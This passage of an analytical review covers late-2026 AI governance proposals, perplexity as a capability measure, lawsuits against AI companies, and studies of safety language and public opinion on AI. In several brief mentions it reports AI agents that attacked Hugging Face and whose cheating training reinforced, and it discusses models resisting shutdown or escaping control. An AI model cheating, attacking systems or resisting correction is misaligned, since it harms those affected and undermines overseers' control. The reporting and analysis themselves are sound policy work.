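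On 30 November both companies went further. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

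Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. In a commentary that shares their title, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because they did suggest a test for the first threshold, which is whether people can still monitor what models do. They also wrote that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Similarly, in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI wanted people around the world to set the bounds for AI democratically, but admitted that it didn't know how to design a way for them to do it.

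*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation, including audits, evaluators with employee-like access, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei also made a promise that Anthropic could keep by itself. For the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research on making future models more capable. He called this an experiment and a "first small step".

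Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thought the amount of slowing down on offer was grossly inadequate. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that it would take six more generations of models to reach a dangerous level, in which case the waiting periods would add up to 84 days. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the September essay to slowing down to 50. He now thought that 85 would have been more accurate.

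Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), which reproduces a TechCrunch report. This delay is at least three times as long as the waiting period.

| Proposal | What it asks for | What would allow further progress | Whom it binds |
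|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | No development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and control, plus strong public support | Nobody |
| Microsoft AI's draft code, September 2026 | Models that never resist correction or shutdown | Doesn't apply; this rule concerns behaviour, not progress | Nobody while it is a draft |
| Amodei's first essay, September 2026 | A slowdown by AI companies | More time to make advanced AI safe | Nobody |
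| OpenAI's proposal, 30 November 2026 | Shared limits on how far AI exceeds people | Proof of adequate safeguards at each limit | Nobody; it sets no first limit |
| Anthropic's waiting period, 30 November 2026 | No use of a new frontier model to improve later ones | The passing of 14 days | Anthropic, by its own promise |

Two weeks is very little, as Häggström says, but the waiting period is the only one of these proposals that contains a number, so an evaluator inside the company could check whether Anthropic kept to it. Anthropic can still abandon it whenever it likes. But California law requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so if Anthropic wrote the waiting period into its framework, breaking it could lead to a fine, at least until the company amended the text. The SAFE AI draft in Congress would go much further if passed, by letting a federal agency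 limit how fast capabilities grow.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

Limiting how capable AI may become requires a way to measure capability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Altman called the article the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens, which are often whole words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p₁* to *p_N*, its perplexity is:

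$$\text{perplexity} = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_N)^{-1/N}$$

Suppose a text continues with the three words "remain in control". A model gives "remain" a probability of 1/8, then "in" 1/2, then "control" 1/4. The product is 1/64, and the perplexity is 4, which means the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice between four equally likely words. A better model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a lower perplexity of 2.

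Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called loss. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains that OpenAI measured its models on its internal source code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99. Overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 40 per cent for GPT-4 and 47 per cent for the mathematical model. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, which corresponds to a probability of about 50 per cent.

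Differences this small would make a limit hard to set. Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. A regulator might therefore choose 0.70 and find out afterwards that the dangerous ability had appeared at 0.72.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures. But he has three objections to using loss as a limit. First, loss covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, so it misses much of what makes a model capable, including what it learns about solving problems and writing code in the next stage, reinforcement learning. Second, companies could manipulate their scores. Third, a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, since improvements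 made that way wouldn't count.

OpenAI's history supports his first objection. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), an article on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models had become much more capable. A company could have made most of that progress without breaking a limit set just below GPT-4's score.

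Ivanov tried to estimate the size of this gap in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among models that anyone can download, scores on a general capability index rose 52 per cent as fast at a fixed perplexity as they did for the best models. If the best scores had been rising by 10 points a year, a cap on perplexity would have left them rising by about 5. The real effect of a cap could be smaller, because companies would put more effort into whatever it didn't cover. Ivanov also isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' models.

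The third objection may be the most serious for anyone worried about control. OpenAI found that training had reinforced some of the cheating by the agents that attacked Hugging Face. If a limit led companies to do more of that kind of training, their models might score the same but be harder to control.

Companies' perplexity scores are also not directly comparable, because companies divide text into tokens differently and use different test material. A common test would help, though it would probably have to be secret and run by somebody independent. As Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal, companies would combine perplexity with other measures, and would not cross a limit until they could better understand and monitor their models. Perplexity seems less useful as a legal limit than as a warning that a new model may be much more capable than the last one.

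### Executives' warnings in court

Some campaigners have gone to court rather than wait for the companies to agree. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The nonprofits want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

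Those warnings help the nonprofits because a company can't easily claim it never imagined a danger that its chief executive has described in public. Altman and Brockman have since also written that having no superintelligence would be better than having one that takes control away from people. A lawyer could then ask why OpenAI is still building more capable models without having set the first limit.

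The companies can answer that they warned of future dangers so that governments would act, and that these warnings are not an admission of unfair conduct today. If courts treated the warnings as confessions, executives would have a reason to stop giving them, and the public would learn less about the risks.

The nonprofits may also struggle to prove they are entitled to sue. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, private plaintiffs generally have to show that they have already lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. The state's attorney general, who sued OpenAI four days later partly under the same law, does not have to show such a loss. He could also cite a break-in, while the nonprofits are asking a judge to stop something mainly because of what it might become.

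## What studies show about company language and public opinion

Executives who warn about AI, or promise to keep people in control of it, are partly trying to persuade the public and lawmakers. Researchers have studied how AI companies write about safety and how different descriptions of AI risk affect ordinary people. They have much less evidence on whether such language changes laws.

### How three companies write about safety

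*What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) analysed 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The study used Google to search each company's site for seven words, including "safety", "harm", "responsibility" and "accountability", and collected the top 25 results. By July 2025, the collection contained 38 blog-style updates, 28 opinion pieces and 9 help or research documents.

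The researchers used critical discourse analysis, which studies how texts make some people's power seem natural or legitimate. Two of them drew up a list of labels, such as "Developer Responsibility" and "Cautious Innovation", and refined it by separately labelling small samples. One of the two then labelled the whole collection, and the team interpreted the patterns, including what the companies had left out.

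The companies wrote a lot about responsibility and described it as shared among many parties. OpenAI declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", while Google asked governments and civil society for guidance and made users partly responsible through its rules on prohibited uses. De and colleagues distinguish this responsibility from accountability, which means having to explain and justify harm that has happened. They found the companies vague about who would face consequences. Rosenbacke and colleagues address the same gap by demanding that a named person answer for each decision.

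The companies also welcomed regulation, with conditions. Google recommended "a cautious approach for governments regarding liability", and Anthropic wanted rules to be "as surgical as possible". De and colleagues cite Anthropic's phrase as an example of resistance to regulation. But in the same document, Anthropic urged governments to act promptly and said burdensome rules could discredit the ones needed to prevent a catastrophe. A more sympathetic reader could read the document as support for regulation. Anthropic's support for SB 53 fits that interpretation, but the bill it later circulated in Congress fits De and colleagues' interpretation better.

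Google conceded that some uses of AI could change society so much that letting companies set the standards would be "undemocratic". De and colleagues think this concession strengthened Google's authority, because treating a few cases as exceptions leaves the company in charge of the rest. They may be right, but they would probably have read anything Google wrote as a claim to authority.

They say openly that they want to caution researchers against legitimising the companies' framing, and their definition of safety includes inclusion, equal access, transparency and accountability. By that definition, even a good document about preventing bioweapons is incomplete. Their standpoint doesn't make the finding about accountability wrong, and it probably helped them notice what was missing. They have posted the documents online, so others can check.

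The study shows that the companies used certain arguments, but not how often they used them. De and colleagues did not compare them with drug companies or carmakers, which may be just as vague about who will answer for future harm. The collection also mixes texts from different periods, including OpenAI's line about humanity from its 2018 charter, so it can't show how the companies' language has changed. De and colleagues say that this language limits external oversight, but they would need evidence about regulators or readers to establish that. They suggest surveys and experiments as a next step.

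### "Human control" in two online communities

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer*, studied two Reddit forums about AI agents. One is about OpenClaw, software for running an agent on one's own computer, and the other is about Moltbook, a social network where agents post and people mostly watch. Shi and DiFranzo collected 2,733 posts and comments, grouped into 698 threads, from 30 January 2026, when both forums became active, to 6 February.

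A program sorted the threads into three topics by looking for words that tend to occur together. One researcher then read the most typical words and some sample threads, and gave each topic a label:

| Label | Share of threads on r/openclaw | Share of threads on r/moltbook |
|---|---|---|
| Human control and oversight | 54.6% | 20.1% |
| Delegating tasks | 34.6% | 0.9% |
| Reliability and execution risk | 10.9% | 79.0% |

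Shi and DiFranzo conclude that r/openclaw and r/moltbook used the phrase "human control" to mean different things. On r/openclaw, they say, it meant limiting what an agent could do, through permissions, spending limits and ways to undo mistakes. On r/moltbook, it had more to do with whether to trust an agent's words and who was responsible for them.

The numbers are weak evidence for this conclusion. "Control" isn't among the ten most typical words of any topic, so the label came from the researcher and not necessarily from the people posting. In the table, r/moltbook discusses reliability far more than r/openclaw does, although the paper elsewhere describes reliability as r/openclaw's concern. The typical words also include "openclaw" and "moltbook", which made the forums easier to tell apart. The difference between the forums' topics was 0.418 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).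 That shows they discussed different things, but they could still mean the same thing by "control".

A better test would collect every post that uses the phrase and have several people classify what the phrase means in each, without knowing which forum the post came from. The conclusion is plausible because governments use the word "safety" so differently, but eight days of Reddit posts add little evidence for it.

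### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Some critics think warnings about human extinction draw attention away from the harm AI already does. In a 2023 editorial, the journal *Nature* told people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes it.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. Each participant saw five headlines with short introductions about either the existential risks, the present harms or the benefits of AI, except for a control group, which saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were,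 or how significant they would be.

The table compares the control group with people who read about existential risks. Capability is on a five-point scale and significance on a ten-point scale.

| Experiment | Participants | AI's capability to cause existential harm | AI's capability to cause present harms | Significance of present harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 Americans | +0.28 | +0.18 | Not reported |
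| May 2024 | 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons | Not reported | Not reported | −0.42 |
| June 2024 | 4,800 Americans | +0.25 | +0.12, not significant after correction | +0.11, not significant |

Only the drop of 0.42 supports the critics, and it narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. It also did not recur in the larger experiment that followed. Participants in all groups rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, so a few alarming headlines evidently don't stop people from caring about bias or misinformation.

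The critics do not seem to have answered the experiments directly, and De and colleagues repeated the claim in 2026. Their best reply would be that Hoes and Gilardi tested the wrong people. Someone filling in a survey can give two dangers high scores without having to choose between them, but a minister has limited staff and a newspaper has limited space. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that a House of Lords committee said fears for human existence must not distract policymakers.

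Critics who say that talk of extinction draws attention away from bias worry about narrow agendas like the Bletchley summit's. But governments neglected bias before anyone in office talked about extinction, so the agenda alone doesn't show that one subject displaced the other. The experiments refute the critics' claim fairly well for the public, but leave open whether it is true of policymakers.

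### Which descriptions move people

Warnings about extinction seem to be a poor way for campaigners to get people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk did worst in every demographic group.

A British trial in March 2026 had a similar result. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the research group Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms and measured their willingness to act. Environmental harm scored 100 on the group's index, job losses 58 and extinction 14. The index seems to set the best result at 100, so a score of 14 doesn't mean 14 per cent of readers would act. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition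 for AI regulation, which is better evidence of willingness to act than a stated intention.

Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* lists the Climate Emergency Fund among the group's recent funders. This funding could be a conflict of interest because the message about environmental harm ranked first, although the group registered its plans before the trial. The two tests also gave different results for messages about jobs, so neither supports a universal ranking.

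Campaigns are already using findings like these. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups held that July and August. It recommends starting with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then describing the attack on Hugging Face, and finally discussing future catastrophes. Focus groups can help a campaign choose its words, but they can't measure how many people those words will persuade.

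Some evidence on persuasion is even weaker. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) polled 89 people at an event at Harvard. Their average estimate of existential risk rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The study had no control group, and people who already put the risk at about 50 per cent on average are hardly typical of the public.

Information about AI can change people's opinions for at least a few days. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* describes an experiment in which workers read expert commentary on AI's effects on society. Sceptics who read about AI's accuracy and consistency became more favourable to government use of it, while learning about risks such as racial bias made opinion less favourable. Being managed by an algorithm didn't change workers' views on using AI in public policy.

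FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) compared several definitions of AI, and 21 per cent of participants said their understanding had changed. The two most effective definitions helped people see that AI detects patterns in data and made them less inclined to think of it as sentient. Critics of the word "rogue" assume that it leads people to blame the machine instead of the company. A similar experiment could test this by describing the Hugging Face attack as either the machine's doing or the company's, then asking people who should pay for the damage.

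### What the polls asked

American polls consistently show that most people think AI is moving too fast. In a late September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64 per cent said so. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that figure, and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) gives the other results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), YouGov polls (2026) and Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* include similar questions. Quinnipiac University asked a different question, easily confused with these, in *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

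| Poll | What it asked about | Result | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January 2026 | Whether the use of AI is moving too quickly | About 60% too quickly, 30% right pace, 6% too slowly | Fox News |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Whether AI is advancing too quickly, with "not sure" as an option | 63% too quickly, 19% right pace, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure | Pew |
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | Whether AI is developing faster than people expected | A slight majority said faster | The university |
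| YouGov, 9–11 May 2026 | Whether AI is advancing too fast | 71% too fast, 2% too slowly | *The Economist* |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Whether AI in the US is developing too fast | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow | The Associated Press and NORC |

Pew and AP-NORC found almost the same share of people who think AI is developing too fast, but AP-NORC found many more who were content with the pace or wanted it faster. Pew's "not sure" option probably accounts for most of this difference. Pew's unsure respondents and those who chose "right pace" or "too slowly" add up to 37 per cent, close to AP-NORC's 35.

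The gap between the parties varies more from poll to poll. When YouGov asked again at the turn of June, 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans said AI was moving too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, the figures were 76 and 54 per cent. President Trump opposed a slowdown because he feared that China would gain an advantage, and some Republicans may have followed him. But the polls can't establish that, because they came from different pollsters who asked slightly different questions. In particular, AP-NORC asked only about AI in the United States.

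People's answers about policy depend heavily on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that argues for stronger safeguards, surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels in June. In its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 63 per cent preferred a ban on more powerful AI when the alternative was no regulation. Only 21 per cent chose a ban when the alternative was mandatory safety standards, so a campaigner could truthfully report either majority or minority support for a ban.

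The institute says that support for federal oversight persists when the wording changes, and oversight did win in all eight versions of the question. But support ranged from 59 per cent for national-security testing to 78 per cent for mandatory standards over no regulation. The version with the most support vividly described the benefits of regulation, stating that the standards would prevent AI from helping to make bioweapons or escaping human control.

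Voters in two polls mostly wanted government rather than companies to be in charge of AI. The AI Policy Institute found that they preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62 per cent to 24. In December 2025, Fox News gave voters a longer list of answers, and 61 per cent chose some part of government, though they disagreed about which part. State governments got 26 per cent, Congress 24 and the president 11. The technology industry was the most common single answer, at 28 per cent.

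People support human control of AI more than they support any particular regulator. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 86 per cent agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 82 per cent agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than people until they can show they control it. However, people tend to agree with statements in surveys, and these statements mentioned no drawbacks. Some respondents might have hesitated if told that using the off switch would also close a hospital.

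These majorities are strong evidence that people dislike the idea of uncontrolled AI, but they don't settle which humans should have control. Hegseth and Amodei could both have told AP-NORC that human control was extremely important while they were fighting over who should decide what Claude was used for.

Support for regulation extends beyond the United States. In Britain, *UK Compass* found that 85 per cent wanted stronger laws to make AI safe, and only 10 per cent had confidence in voluntary industry guidelines. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries how far they agreed that "AI requires regulation". It found that support was broad and did not depend on political ideology or trust in government. People who thought AI was very risky were more supportive, but this correlation doesn't show that frightening people would change their views on regulation.

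### From opinion to law

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* attributes the gap between public concern and legislation to organised lobbying. It cites a well-known study by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who compared Americans' preferences with what the government did on nearly 1,800 policy questions and found that average citizens had almost no independent influence. Average and wealthy Americans often want the same things, however, so ordinary people often get their way. The study's data also end in 2002, long before any lobbying about chatbots.

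The LessWrong post argues that money decides the outcome while an issue is obscure, but votes count once candidates have to answer for their position. Its best evidence comes from data centres. More than 800 American community groups oppose them, and in 2025 such opposition stalled over $156 billion of planned construction. One Pennsylvania petition with about 1,800 signatures stopped a project. By comparison, the largest protest by PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people in London.

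The comparison shows that the public can change decisions about AI, but it makes the message seem more important than it is. A town council can refuse one building, and its members live near the people angry about it, but no single council or parliament can grant a request to prevent human extinction. Voters also lack an obvious way to express their concern at national elections, since 39 per cent told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party to handle AI well.

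Experiments on legislators are rare. In *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI policy group to email more than 7,000 American state legislators. They found that stories about AI prompted about as much engagement as expert information, but they measured engagement by responses such as clicking on a link, not by votes on bills. No similar experiment from 2026 seems to have tested whether words such as "extinction", "security" or "human control" change how legislators vote.

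Legislators' reasons are also hard to study afterwards. *Regulating AI* (2026) examined state committee reports because the text of a law reveals little about why people supported it. The researchers did no interviews, since state officials are hard to recruit, and they note that recordings of debates are not always public.

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute found that only 16 per cent of voters would bar states from regulating AI. Trahan later revised her bill, the FRONTIER Act, to leave stronger state laws in place. She may have been responding to public opinion, but safety groups had also asked for that change.
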